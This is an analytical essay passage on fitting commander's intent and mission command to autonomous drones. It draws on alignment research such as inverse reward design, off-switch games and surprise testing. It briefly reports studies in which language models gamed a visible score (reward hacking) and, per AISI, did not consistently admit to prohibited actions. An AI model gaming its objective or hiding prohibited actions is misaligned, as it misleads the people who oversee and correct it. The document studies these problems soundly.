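Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested language models in small grid worlds with a visible score and a hidden one that measured what the designers wanted. In a boat race with an estimated maximum hidden score of about 45, one model's hidden score rose from −9 to 22 when the researchers told it to complete laps. A related model with reasoning training scored 48 without being told. Most of the prompts withheld the aim, so some of the poor scores probably reflect bad guesses about the task more than gaming the score.

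The oddest result came from a model that seemed to accept being switched off. It scored very well on the hidden measure, but its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the "interrupt" square for an object to collect and walked into it. It was right by luck, like some of the company commanders in Shattuck's experiment.

None of these rates should be applied to a drone, because across the 21 games in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), a model's tendency to cheat in one setting did not predict its behaviour in another. The studies are a reason not to assume that more capable models no longer have this problem, but finding the rate for a weapon will require testing that weapon.

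### Treating the order as evidence

A machine could take the stated objective less literally. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, suggest treating it as evidence of what the author wants, to be read in the light of the situations the author had in mind. They assume that people write objectives which work well in those situations. As a formula:

P(stated objective | real preferences) ∝ exp(β × V)

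V measures how good the machine's behaviour would be, by the author's real preferences, if it followed the stated objective in the situations the author expected. β measures how good the author is at writing objectives. Applying Bayes' rule to this formula gives the probability of each possible set of real preferences, given what the author wrote.

How much the drones can learn from the commander's silence about the bridge depends on the circumstances in which he wrote the order. If he wrote it during a general withdrawal, when every friendly unit was already behind the river, he would have used the same words whether or not he cared about keeping bridges for friendly troops, so the drones can learn nothing from his silence. Suppose instead that the plan already included a counterattack across that bridge. If half of all commanders would care about the bridge, and one who cared would forget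 to mention it one time in ten, his silence lowers the chance that he cares to about 9 per cent.

"Inverse Reward Design" tests its method in a simulated world called Lavaland. The designer writes an objective for a robot, expecting it to meet only grass, dirt and a target, but the robot also meets lava. A robot that takes the objective literally may drive straight into the lava, because the objective doesn't penalise it. With inverse reward design, the robot infers that the designer would have written the same objective whether or not they minded lava. It then chooses the route that does best under the worst plausible interpretation of the objective, and so avoids the lava.

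The method also worked when the robot had no "lava" category and only raw sensor readings. It did worse when a classifier first sorted the terrain into grass, dirt or target, because inferring the designer's wishes from those categories made it harder to work out where the stated objective might be unreliable. Military target recognition often works in a similar way, choosing the best match from a list of categories, so this weakness would matter in the field.

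Planning for the worst interpretation also has drawbacks. In the worst case at the bridge, destroying it scores 18 points and striking the vehicles scores 80, so the drones would strike the vehicles however small p was. At p = 0.05, destroying the bridge is worth 94 points, so striking the vehicles gives up 14. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would also avoid good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold. New things are rare in Lavaland but common in battle, and an enemy who learned that the drones avoided anything unfamiliar would make his tanks look unfamiliar.

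The real preferences must also be among the possibilities the software considers. If it has no variable for what friendly troops may need, it cannot infer those needs. The method assumes that authors make fairly random mistakes, but commanders' omissions seem to be systematic, since most of the American statements in Klein's sample left out the higher purpose.

### Learning from the commander during the task

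Inverse reward design starts from a single message, whereas in an assistance game the machine keeps learning what the person wants while they work together. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines an assistance game as one between a human who knows what each outcome is worth and a robot that doesn't. Both receive the same score, which depends on the human's preferences. They start with the same beliefs about what those preferences might be, and each can see the state of the world and what the other does.

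Because the human and the robot share a score, the human can raise it by teaching the robot. In one of their examples, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Say a paperclip is worth 0.52 and a staple 0.48. A person working alone would make two paperclips, but the robot would conclude from this that paperclips matter most and make 90, worth 46.8. If the person makes one of each instead, giving up 0.04, the robot can infer that the preference is slight and make 50 of each, worth 50. A back-brief involves a similar trade, because it takes time now and improves what the subordinate does later.

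*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives a related model of when to ask. A robot can act, switch itself off, or propose an action and let the human decide. If the human decides rationally, proposing first is never worse, and it is strictly better whenever the action could turn out either good or bad. The gain is the smaller of the action's expected benefit in the cases where it is good and its expected harm in the cases where it is bad. At the bridge with p = 0.3, destruction beats striking by 18 points with probability 0.7 and loses by 62 with probability 0.3. The expected benefit is 12.6 and the expected harm is 18.6, so asking is worth 12.6 points, the same answer as before.

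The theorem assumes that waiting carries no penalty and that the human answers correctly. If headquarters answers wrongly one time in five, the gain at the bridge falls by half, to 6.4 points, and if it is wrong more than about 40 per cent of the time, the drones do better not to ask. An example from the original research is a self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery, which should not offer the child an off switch. An exhausted staff officer is more reliable, but may not know about a counterattack that the division planned an hour ago.

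The drones and headquarters also have different information, since the drones see the tanks and headquarters knows the plan. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) analyses this situation and finds that a machine that shares the human's goals can have good reason to act without asking. Giving the human better information can even make the machine ask less often, so better intelligence at headquarters won't necessarily lead the drones to consult it more.

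*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), a recent version of the assistance game, still gives both sides the same starting beliefs. Suppose the drones' software puts p at 0.05, while the staff, who have seen the plan, would put it at 0.5. The software calculates that asking is worth only 3.1 points. If the delay loses 5 points, the drones destroy the bridge without asking. By the staff's estimate, they have chosen a plan worth 58 points over one worth 80.

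The drones also serve more than one commander, and the battalion under attack wants to destroy the bridge that the division wants to keep. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) study robots that serve several people with different preferences, and warn that those people may have an incentive to mislead the robot. In an army, rank settles whose wishes come first, which removes part of the difficulty. But the drones still have to find out what the division wants, and a frightened battalion commander has good reason to exaggerate the threat.

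The basic game also has no enemy to jam the link or send false messages.

### Orders as incomplete contracts

Economists and lawyers have dealt with a similar problem in contracts for decades. Nobody can write a complete contract, which would specify what the agent receives for every action in every possible circumstance. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare the reasons for this with the reasons why designers give machines the wrong objectives. People cannot think of every contingency, drafting takes effort, and some things that matter are impossible to describe or check. Sometimes the parties leave a gap on purpose because they expect to know more later and renegotiate. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the same argument to language models.

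All these reasons apply to a commander, who has less time than a lawyer and faces an opponent trying to create circumstances that the order doesn't cover. If gaps are unavoidable, it makes sense to design for them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call wrongly specified rewards "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

Contract theory also predicts that a school that pays teachers by test results will get more test preparation and less of whatever the tests miss, so the school may do better to pay a fixed salary. An army can easily count the vehicles its weapons destroy, but it can't easily measure its freedom to move next week, so it might deliberately reduce the reward for destroying vehicles. If stopping the tanks is worth 50 points instead of 100 and losing the bridge still subtracts 80, the drones destroy the bridge only when p is below about 0.11. This protects the bridge better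 but gives less weight to stopping the tanks, a tradeoff few commanders would like.

People manage with incomplete contracts because much of the agreement lies outside the text. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a worker who is paid for each box she carries across a room. If a vase appears in her path, she walks round it, although the contract doesn't mention vases. She knows that breaking it would be wrong and that she might lose pay, her job or her reputation. A robot given the same terms knocks it over. Adding a rule against breaking things wouldn't be enough, because the boxes might hold urgent medical supplies, and then nobody would care about the vase. Similarly, destroying a bridge can be sensible in one battle and disastrous in another.

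The comparison with contracts assumes that somebody can fill the gaps soon enough. A court can fill them months later, which is good enough for a missed delivery but not for a demolished bridge. Renegotiating during a mission requires a working radio. The worker's caution also depends partly on penalties that she understands and wants to avoid, and those penalties have no obvious equivalent for a drone.

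### Synthesized command and control

In May 2026 Elise Annett and James Giordano of the US National Defense University proposed building the commander's intent into the software. Their Breaking Defense article, *Synthesized Command & Control*, begins with a good criticism of the usual safeguard, in which a person approves each strike. By the time a machine requests approval, its earlier decisions may have narrowed the commander's options. Drones that had flown into position to attack the bridge might no longer be able to reach the lead vehicles, and the commander could only approve or reject the worse plan.

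One proposal would translate intent into constraints and weights that apply throughout the operation. It describes a machine's behaviour as a spectrum, A(f), like the mix of low and high notes in a piece of music. Low frequencies represent things that change slowly, such as the commander's intent and policy limits, and high frequencies represent quick reactions to local events. A weighting function, W(f), strengthens or weakens each part of the spectrum according to priorities, risk and conditions. The result, S(f), is what the machine actually does. The same researchers are also working with fuzzy logic, which allows a statement to be partly true, so that control can shift by degrees between person and machine.

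The difficulty is choosing the weights, and the article doesn't explain how to do it. In the bridge example, suppose an officer wants to stress that the tanks must not get through, and raises the value of success from 100 to 500. Destroying the bridge now leads by 90 points before subtracting the penalty for its loss, which is still 80. The drones will therefore destroy it even when they estimate a 100% chance that friendly troops need it. The decision changes once the value of success passes about 444, but the officer couldn't tell that from the number 500 alone.

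If the designers never thought of the friendly troops, the weights can't make the machine take them into account, because a weighting function can only strengthen or weaken what is already in the machine's behaviour.

The article's treatment of time is also doubtful. It places intent in the slow part of the spectrum, which the system preserves while it adapts to events. But the bridge is needed for the division's plan, which can change in an hour. The drones would then keep following an intent that the commander had already abandoned. According to the article's diagram, influence moves from supervision to autonomous response as conditions become more dynamic, so the machine gets the most freedom when its stored intent is most likely to be out of date.

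The proposal is an opinion piece, so it would be unfair to expect a finished design, but its notation is inconsistent. S(f) means the system's actual behaviour in the text and "supervisory constraints" in the diagram's caption. The article also contains no measurements or tests of its promised "measurable control surface".

Existing methods could supply some of what is missing. Commanders could rank possible outcomes, including unpleasant ones, and engineers could fit the weights to those rankings, much as Winner and colleagues compared rankings to measure how well people had understood an intent. The system could also keep a range of plausible weights instead of a single set, and ask for guidance when those weights led to different answers and there was time. The Breaking Defense article mentions adjusting control for confidence and risk, but does not say what the machine should do if the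 weights are wrong.

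## How shared understanding fills in what orders leave unsaid

Engineers can't assign a weight to something they never thought of, and commanders don't think of everything either. The battalion commander's order to the platoon at the river doesn't mention the family at the mill, refugees who may come down the road, or the neighbouring platoon, which would want to know if the anti-tank team left the bridge. He leaves these out because he expects the lieutenant to handle them sensibly.

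### Explicit and implicit intent

*Re-Conceptualizing Command and Control*, a 2002 paper by the Canadian defence scientists Pigeau and McCann, points out how much any organisation relies on unwritten expectations. Workers who want to obstruct production without striking can work to rule, doing only what their written duties require. This is effective because no set of rules covers all the small problems that people normally solve out of good will.

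Later work divided a commander's intent into explicit and implicit intent. Explicit intent is what the commander states, including anything he adds when subordinates ask. Implicit intent is what he leaves unsaid to save time, assuming subordinates already know it. People share explicit intent mostly by talking, and implicit intent mostly by belonging to the same organisation for years.

An order can be short because trained soldiers already rule out most possible plans as illegal, unprofessional or unethical. If there are 1,000 ways to hold a river, and each yes-or-no instruction at best halves the remaining options, picking out one plan takes at least ten instructions. If training has already ruled out 990 of them, it takes at least four. A commander who can't count on that training must also explain what not to do, and bad plans far outnumber good ones.

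Commanders seem to behave as this account predicts. Peder Beausang asked 12 Canadian and 12 Swedish senior commanders to graph the effort they put into making their intent clear during a year-long operation. Most showed high effort for the first four to six months, then a steep fall. Pigeau and McCann think the commanders reduced their effort because they had become confident that subordinates understood them. That is plausible, but they may also have had less left to explain. In Shattuck's experiment, time served together had no apparent link to success, so the commanders' confidence may have grown faster than their subordinates' understanding.

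John Boyd, an American air force colonel who lectured on strategy, thought that "the secret of the German command and control system lies in what's unstated", as *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* quotes him. He probably accepted too much of the legend about the German army, but the observation doesn't depend on it. A Canadian critic of written intent statements makes a similar point in *Short Bursts*, arguing that the notable commanders of earlier wars never wrote such paragraphs because they didn't need to. (The American order format of 1905 did have a place for the commander's intentions, so the claim fits Canada better than the United States.)

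Pigeau and McCann add that subordinates need more than shared knowledge. They also need comparable reasoning ability, to work out a new answer when nobody is there to ask, and comparable commitment, to make the effort. Employees who work to rule know what their employer wants, but they aren't committed to it, so they follow instructions only to the letter. A machine that lacked the shared knowledge would always follow instructions this way because it couldn't fill in what they left unsaid.

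### What soldiers learn before the order arrives

Jensen and Kwon (2025), in *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command*, say that mission command depends on education and shared experience more than on rigid procedures. Several practices supply the agreement, and each transmits something different:

- Schooling gives officers a common stock of cases. An officer who has studied how German glider troops captured the Belgian fort of Eben-Emael in 1940 learns a good deal from hearing a colleague compare a new plan to it.
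- Doctrine gives words a fixed meaning, so that "delay" means the same thing to the person who writes it and the person who reads it.
- Drills transmit sequence and timing. Everyone knows roughly what a platoon does when it is ambushed and how long that takes, so nobody has to order it and the neighbours can predict it.
- Rehearsals show the plan from other people's positions. The lieutenant learns who will be on the north road at ten o'clock, and whose plan fails if he leaves early.
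- The back-brief carries information the other way, by telling the commander what the subordinate took the order to mean.

Schooling, doctrine and drills apply to any river, while rehearsals and back-briefs cover a particular river on a particular morning. A newly arrived lieutenant may know the general principles as well as anyone but nothing about the local situation. Hepworth and colleagues explain that Australian doctrine makes the commander responsible for ensuring that everyone in the organisation understands the problem.

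How much a back-brief reveals about a subordinate's understanding depends on the commander's questions. A subordinate can repeat the commander's phrases from memory without understanding them. Asking the subordinate what would make him abandon the plan is more informative because the answer isn't in the order.

### Training on doctrine and past decisions

Training data is the closest machine counterpart to schooling. Jensen and Kwon think a soldier could state an intent to an autonomous swarm if the software shared the soldier's reference points. They want the US Army to keep a "living inventory" of these references as data, drawn partly from how leaders make decisions in training. Their article proposes this idea but reports no trial of it.

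Manuals would give a model definitions and official reasons. Records of decisions would show it what officers do in particular situations, which manuals often don't cover, but they usually leave out the officers' reasons. Suppose that in fifty recorded exercises the platoon at the river stayed until the time stated in the order, because the battalion was always late. A model could learn from this that platoons stay until the stated time. Its decisions would match the officers' in every recorded case, but the first time the battalion got away early, it would keep the drones at the river two hours longer than necessary.

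The records would also contain mistakes. If an army had trained a model on the decisions of Shattuck's company commanders, most of the examples would have been decisions their superior didn't want. Somebody would have to add the superior's judgement to each record, and preferably any other options he would have accepted, so the inventory would take much more work to build than a collection of exercise logs.

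### Shared vocabularies

In computing, an ontology is a formal description of the kinds of things in a domain and the relations between them. In *Onto4MAT*, Hepworth, Baxter and Abbass (2022) built one for teams of people and artificial agents, so that both would represent their shared world in the same terms. They illustrated it with shepherding, in which one agent steers a swarm roughly as a dog steers sheep.

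*JSwarm* (2022) provides a small language for the same kind of task, modelled on Jingulu, an Aboriginal language of northern Australia with only three main verbs: do, go and come. A Jingulu speaker combines one of these with a root that gives the specific meaning. "Have" plus "come" means to bring something, and "see" plus "do" means to look. The three verbs suit a swarm because simple swarm models describe all behaviour as moving towards something, moving away from it or staying put.

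As with battle management language, the machine can report in the same terms as its instructions, so a person can compare the two. However, the published support consists of worked examples, which show that the vocabulary can express a shepherding task but not that it helps people understand a swarm better. The language still needs usability trials in realistic conditions.

Matching words can also hide a disagreement. *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* (2026) warns that vocabulary two agents share "may still mean different things to each". For example, the commander and the drones at the river might both use the term "civilian", but the commander means anyone who isn't taking part in the fighting, while the drones' software applies the term to people without a visible weapon. Their reports could agree for weeks, until a farmer comes out of the mill with a shotgun to check on a noise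 and the commander would call him a civilian but the software would not.

Most such vocabularies describe objects and actions, but an ontology can also include purposes. *Towards an Intention Abstraction Layer for Autonomous Industrial Systems* (2026) proposes this for industrial plants. Agents would register their intentions in a shared record, monitor them while the plant runs, and retire them when they no longer apply. Older coordination methods, such as letting agents bid for tasks, have no shared representation of why agents are doing a task. A similar record could have helped with the loitering munition that kept circling after the bombers had gone home, if something had marked its purpose as fulfilled and the update had reached the munition.

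### Displays of the machine's reasoning

The situation awareness-based transparency model, which Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory published in 2014, sets out what a machine should show its operator. It has three levels. For the drones at the river, a display might contain:

1. What the machine is doing and trying to achieve: "Moving two drones to the ford to stop vehicles crossing."
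2. Why: "Four vehicles have turned off the road towards the ford, and the bridge is quiet."
3. What it expects, and how sure it is: "Arrival in three minutes, probably before the vehicles. Two of the four are unidentified."

In a 2016 simulator experiment by Joseph Mercado and colleagues, people directed unmanned vehicles using software that recommended plans. In three of every eight missions, the software's first choice was wrong because it lacked information such as the commander's intent. Participants were better at judging whether a recommendation was right when the software showed them more information about it, and neither their workload nor their response time increased.

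This is good evidence for the display, since the participants were correcting the kind of error that implicit intent is supposed to prevent. But they supplied the missing understanding themselves. If jamming cuts the link, nobody sees the display, and the drones have no more information about the commander's wishes than they did before.

The display's second level gives a reason for the software's choice, but software can generate a plausible reason that played no part in that choice. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* cites studies in which operators under pressure followed a program's recommendations without checking them. A well-written reason might make operators even less likely to check.

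### What the commander has to know about the machine

Shared understanding also requires the commander to understand the subordinate. A battalion commander who knows that one of his captains is cautious will give that captain a blunter order. He can tailor an order to a machine only if he knows how it tends to go wrong. For example, he would mention ambulances in the order if he knew that its recognition software assigns every vehicle to the nearest category on a list that doesn't include them.

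In the *JSwarm* design, the human team has to monitor and understand the software that guides the swarm, and correct it when it departs from what they want. Jensen and Kwon would teach combat leaders the basics of machine learning and how new systems combine data to make a recommendation. General knowledge of machine learning is useful, but it doesn't help leaders much in predicting how a particular drone will behave at a particular river. Practice with the actual system, including its failures, is probably worth more, just as a commander learns more about a captain by working with that captain.

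According to the Australian Army Research Centre's *Mission Command and Artificial Intelligence*, a machine must interpret the commander's intent, communicate its own intent to the people and machines around it, and do both within the time available.

### The machine's back-brief

A language model can give a back-brief in fluent English, and a longer one than the picture drawn by Schadd and colleagues' planning tool, but its fluency is weak evidence that it has understood the order. Language models paraphrase easily, whereas a lieutenant has usually had to think about an order to put it into his own words.

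The commander at the river would learn more by asking the machine what the drones will do if, for example, the battalion gets away by ten, a bus drives onto the bridge, or the enemy stops and turns around. He should choose the questions himself, because questions the machine selects will tend to cover what its designers already thought of.

It also matters which software produces the answer. If the language model writes an answer about the bus, it may describe a sensible decision that the separate planning software wouldn't make. It would be safer to run the planning software on a simulated bus and show the commander the result.

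### Whether a large model already shares the understanding

A large language model is trained on more doctrine and military history than any officer has read. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) argues that agents built on such models suit command and control better than older software because they can query further sources when reports conflict and change how they combine data to fit the mission. On this view, a model that handles unstated requirements has whatever understanding the job needs. Commanders also judge a lieutenant by what he does, since they can't observe what he is thinking.

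The opposing view is that a model may say what someone with understanding would say without having that understanding. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) gives a way to measure this, starting from why exams work for people. Somebody who believes that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will write every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions reveal the mistake. People can misinterpret a concept in only a limited number of ways, and a good exam is a set of questions chosen so that nobody with one of those misinterpretations would answer all of them correctly. If a model can misinterpret the concept in some other way, it may pass the exam and still be wrong elsewhere.

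The study tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. Even after defining a concept correctly, they failed about 40 per cent of the tasks that asked them to produce or edit an example of it. They also got roughly 28 per cent of yes-or-no questions about whether something was an example wrong, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. These models are now several generations old, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest. The warning about exams still holds because it doesn't depend on how often any one model fails.

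Back-briefs didn't reliably test the understanding of Shattuck's company commanders either, so people differ less from models than this account suggests, at least in war. But some of the commanders' mistakes were regular in the way Mancoridis and colleagues describe. An officer who thinks a delay means holding ground will hold ground every time, and his commander can discover this in one exercise. A model, however, might define the term correctly, plan four delays properly and hold its ground in the fifth.

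More recently, *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) directly tested whether 16 models meet requirements that users leave unstated. The models received requests such as "Delete old documents to free up space" in simulated worlds based on the actions available on an iPhone. The user doesn't mention that they want to keep current projects and files that have no backup, but the model can identify those files by looking. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3 per cent of the 205 scenarios.

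That figure doesn't show how often models fail at ordinary requests, because Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, of the data-labelling company Labelbox, kept only scenarios that at least one leading model had failed and at least one had passed. Newer models may also do better. Since some model at the time could handle each scenario, the results suggest that the models' grasp of implicit requirements was patchy rather than absent. A subordinate with patchy understanding is difficult to command because the commander can't tell beforehand which orders need more detail.

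*AURA* (2026) reports that models do better when they first infer what the person wants. On 100 questions whose literal wording hid the real need, GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, covered about 73 per cent of what the person needed. That rose to about 80 per cent when the model inferred the person's intent and used it to choose which facts to look up. This step helped least when the visible situation already made the answer clear. Inferring what a partner believes appears to be harder. *Towards an Intention Abstraction Layer for Autonomous Industrial Systems* cites a benchmark in which language-model agents coordinated well on conditions they could observe but struggled to reason about each other's beliefs and intentions.

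Both sides are partly right, because shared understanding has a general part and a local part. A large model's training text can supply much of the general part, which officers learn through schooling, though less dependably. It can't supply local knowledge, such as what a unit worked out in this morning's rehearsal and never wrote down. For the general part, the two views predict different behaviour. If a model uses the purpose of an order, its decisions should change when the purpose changes and stay the same when only the wording does. If it imitates familiar answers, its decisions should follow the wording and get worse as situations become less like those in its training data.

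### A surprise test for machines

The Australian Army Research Centre suggests the Turing Test as a benchmark for military AI, since it would be unwise to rely on a machine that couldn't pass it. But the Turing Test asks whether a machine can converse like a person, and a machine could do that by giving excellent back-briefs and then misapplying its orders. Shattuck's surprise reports are a better basis because they test decisions. A machine would likewise receive an order, make a plan and then meet a surprise, with the commander's acceptable and forbidden responses written down beforehand. For a group of drones, the test also needs some further arrangements:

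- The complete system, including the planning software, takes the test in simulation and briefs its plan back first.
- Some surprises depend on the stated purpose and others on things that nobody mentioned, such as the family at the mill.
- Before each run, the commander also predicts what the machine will do.
- Testers cut the radio link before the surprise. The simulation contains the facts the machine needs, and the testers log which ones it looks up.
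- Company commanders take the same test, and judges assess all the decisions without knowing who or what made them.

Each surprise should be tested with matched versions of the order. In one, the platoon's drones hold the river until noon so that the battalion can withdraw. In another, they hold it until noon so that the enemy keeps believing the battalion is in the village. The surprise in both is that the battalion has got away by ten, so the drones should leave in the first version and stay in the second. A machine that ignores the purpose will do the same thing both times, so it will get half of the runs right but never both runs in a pair. A machine that chooses at random will get both right in a quarter of the pairs, on average. A third version states the first purpose in different words, and the decision should be the same as in the first.

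Scoring by pairs makes lucky answers count for less. It also shows whether the stated purpose made any difference, which Shattuck's experiment couldn't show. The log shows whether the drones checked the battalion's location before leaving at ten, regardless of any explanation they generate afterwards.

Shared understanding also requires the commander to understand the machine, and the accuracy of his predictions measures how well he does. A machine might choose acceptable responses nine times out of ten while the commander predicts only five of them. He could reasonably let it work alone on a task where any acceptable response will do, but he would have trouble coordinating it with artillery.

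Testers need many different surprises and have to keep them out of the training data. About 100 would be enough to estimate the machine's success rate to within 10 percentage points, and getting within 5 points would take nearly 400. Repeating one surprise a thousand times doesn't help much, because it only shows how the machine handles that surprise. Estimating the rate of rare disasters takes even more surprises. If a machine gets through 300 different surprises without doing anything the commander had forbidden, its true rate of forbidden actions could still be as high as about one in a hundred.

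## How trust is built and how much freedom it justifies

Suppose that in 300 surprise tests the drones at the river never did anything the commander had forbidden. He still has to decide whether they may attack on their own when the radio link goes down. He would face much the same decision with a new lieutenant, but in that case he could consult doctrine.

### Trust and control in the doctrine

The U.S. Army's *ADP 6-0* (2019), which lists the seven principles of mission command, describes trust between commanders and subordinates as mutual. Commanders give more authority to subordinates who have shown skill and whose judgement they trust. Subordinates use their initiative more readily when they expect the commander to support them even if the result is bad. Trust between neighbouring units also matters, because a commander who trusts the unit next to him can adjust to its change of plan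 without waiting for headquarters to instruct both.

Ben Jensen, a professor at the Marine Corps University, told an Association of the United States Army symposium in November 2019 that "mission command really is a management of trust", according to the defence news site C4ISRNET. Such trust reduced the need for written orders in Major General J. Lawton Collins's VII Corps during the 1944–45 campaign in Europe. His staff served with him almost without a break, and he visited his main subordinates constantly. The corps issued only 20 written field orders in the whole campaign, about two a month.

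Officers without that kind of record get less freedom. The U.S. Army expects leaders to give more direction and keep more control until they are satisfied that subordinates understand the task and the standard, and can work within the intent. Leaders then give more latitude as their confidence grows. This should start in training, where mistakes do little harm. Commanders should let subordinates find their own solutions and step in only to prevent a serious problem. They may let a subordinate act on an excessively risky decision as a lesson, provided it endangers nobody's life. They should support subordinates who make honest mistakes, but not those who keep making the same one.

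The right level of control also depends on the task. In May 1940, General Ewald von Kleist's armoured group had to get through the Ardennes on a few narrow roads, following complicated march tables. Some of his commanders found their assigned routes too restrictive and made their own arrangements, which threatened to jam the column. On the second day, Kleist blamed the trouble on independent decisions by junior leaders and threatened offenders with the death penalty. A few days later, at the Meuse, he expected those same commanders to show initiative continuously.

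Heinz Guderian ignored or disobeyed several of Kleist's directives in the first week, then offered his resignation in an argument over a short pause. To his surprise, Kleist accepted it. The Army's account suggests that if Guderian had been less difficult during the march, he might have had more support later, when taking risks would have achieved more. That is a guess, but it fits the general rule that an officer's conduct under tight control partly determines how much freedom he is given later.

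The ordinary rule of close control has an exception in large-scale combat, where units get reshuffled so often that commanders "must assume a basic level of trust" in the competence of new teams. That assumption relies on the new teams having had the same schooling and using the same doctrine and professional language. Every army has seen thousands of officers come out of that schooling and knows roughly what they can do. An advocate of intent-driven weapons could cite the exception to argue that a commander in a big war should also trust a machine he has never worked with. But an army has no such experience with a new type of drone, so the ordinary rule seems the better guide to how doctrine would treat it.

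### Trust in motives and reliance on performance

Bunker concluded that mutual trust doesn't carry over to machines at all. Roff and Danks (2018), in *Trust but Verify*, reach a similar conclusion, but their argument is more useful because it separates two things that people call trust. The first depends only on whether something is predictable and reliable, so people can trust a rifle or a parachute in this sense. The second is interpersonal and requires some understanding of the other party's values, beliefs and dispositions.

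Trust based on a subordinate's values differs most from trust based on his past performance in situations that nobody has seen before. A battalion commander may never have watched his lieutenant deal with a bus full of civilians on a bridge. But if he knows that the lieutenant would sooner take a risk himself than fire near civilians, he can make a fair guess at what the lieutenant would do. A record of past performance doesn't support that guess unless it includes a similar situation.

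Roff and Danks argue that a truly autonomous weapon won't be predictable enough for the first kind of trust, because war keeps changing the conditions it adapts to. Soldiers would therefore need the second kind, but the way armies currently buy, train with and deploy weapons prevents it from developing. Their argument doesn't apply to every weapon that meets the American definition. Their slides, *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, are about machines that respond to shifts in context and plan beyond an immediate goal, which Roff and Danks thought were probably still in the near future. A Harpy does neither, so a soldier can rely on it roughly as he relies on a mine.

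The weak step in the argument is inferring that unpredictable methods lead to untrustworthy results. Grant couldn't have predicted Sherman's route through Georgia, and he didn't need to. Likewise, the commander at the river doesn't need to know which drone will watch the ford, as long as he can count on none of them firing south of the road. Engineers may be able to make a few such limits very reliable even when the rest of the behaviour varies.

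*Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* is more moderate. It accepts that unreliable weapons threaten the principle of distinction, the duty to tell combatants from civilians, but argues that unreliability affects how, when and where armies may use such weapons and doesn't justify a single verdict on all of them. A drone that often mistakes tractors for tanks would be a terrible choice for farmland at harvest time but might be acceptable in an empty desert. This answers the claim that soldiers need interpersonal trust before they can use these weapons at all. It doesn't help a commander who has to send drones somewhere without knowing what they will meet, and mission command between people is most useful in that situation.

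Soldiers' familiarity with a machine's dispositions may be a less dependable basis for trust than its test record, since a commander who has only the record at least knows what he is relying on. *Principles into Practice*, a set of British military-ethics cards, treats transparency about how a weapon reaches its decisions as crucial for interpersonal trust, but a machine's stated reasons may have played no part in its decision. Even between people, familiarity is less dependable than it feels, since Shattuck found no link between time served together and success.

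According to McFarland (2022), in *Reconciling Trust and Control in the Regulation of Autonomous Military Systems*, states discuss how humans can ensure specific or tightly constrained behaviour, but hardly ever discuss relying on trust. That approach suits the Harpy much better than a machine under mission command, because a commander delegates so that he doesn't have to specify the behaviour.

A subordinate's trust in the commander is partly unnecessary when the subordinate is a machine. A lieutenant who expects blame will wait for orders, but a drone has no career to protect and will use as much initiative as its software allows. However, trust also encourages subordinates to report bad news promptly, and a machine's lack of fear doesn't guarantee that it will do so. The models that AISI tested did not consistently admit to prohibited actions.

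### Too much trust and too little

If a commander can judge a machine only by its record of performance, his confidence should match that record. Researchers call this calibrated trust. Over-trust means relying on a machine where it performs badly, as the Patriot crews did in 2003. Under-trust means refusing to rely on it where it performs well, which can also kill people, for example when a crew insists on checking a missile warning by hand when there is no time to do so.

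Trust has to be calibrated to each situation. Suppose the drones identify vehicles correctly 99 per cent of the time on the open bridge and 70 per cent of the time under the trees at the ford. An officer who has heard that they are "about 90 per cent accurate" will trust them too little at the bridge and far too much at the ford, even if that figure is correct as an average.

One experiment measured calibration directly by asking 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and a comparable sample of the public from several countries to identify a target. Participants then received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. Dropping a right answer because the algorithm gave a wrong one is automation bias, and rejecting good advice because it came from an algorithm is algorithm aversion. Defense One (2026) reports that the cadets were less than half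 as likely as the public to show automation bias and scored nearly twice as high on knowledge of AI.

West Point had made humans and machines a special academic theme in 2024–25, and Defense One suggests that this and similar efforts worked. They may have, but comparing cadets with the public can't separate the effects of West Point's teaching from those of its admissions. The cadets were also not under fire.

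Most other studies ask people about their attitudes. In *Trust but verify*, Lushenko (2024) found that service members generally questioned the merits of teaming with machines in a hypothetical war against a near-equal opponent. Their trust depended on the machine's technical specifications, how effective they thought it was, and whether regulators oversaw it. By contrast, researchers often assume that cadets will trust AI in future wars, as Lushenko and Sparrow note in *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets’ Attitudes About Future War* (2024).

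*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko 2026) reports a conjoint experiment on strategic-level decisions, run in October 2023 with officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. In a conjoint experiment, respondents judge invented systems whose features vary at random, so the researcher can estimate how much each feature matters. This is better than asking people what they care about, because they often don't know. The experiment measures what makes officers willing to trust a system, but an army also needs to know whether they trust the right ones, since a polished specification could raise trust in a bad machine as easily as in a good one.

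Experience seems to build trust, judging by the survey on unmanned aircraft that Michael cites. But people can also become comfortable with a machine because nothing has gone wrong yet. King's College London's *Trusted autonomous systems in defence* (2021) called the armed forces' trust in such systems underdeveloped and the area significantly under-researched. The later studies have added some evidence about attitudes but very little about behaviour.

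### How many clean trials it takes

Whether "nothing has gone wrong yet" means much depends on how many chances there were for something to go wrong. If a machine fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent, the probability of n trials without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ

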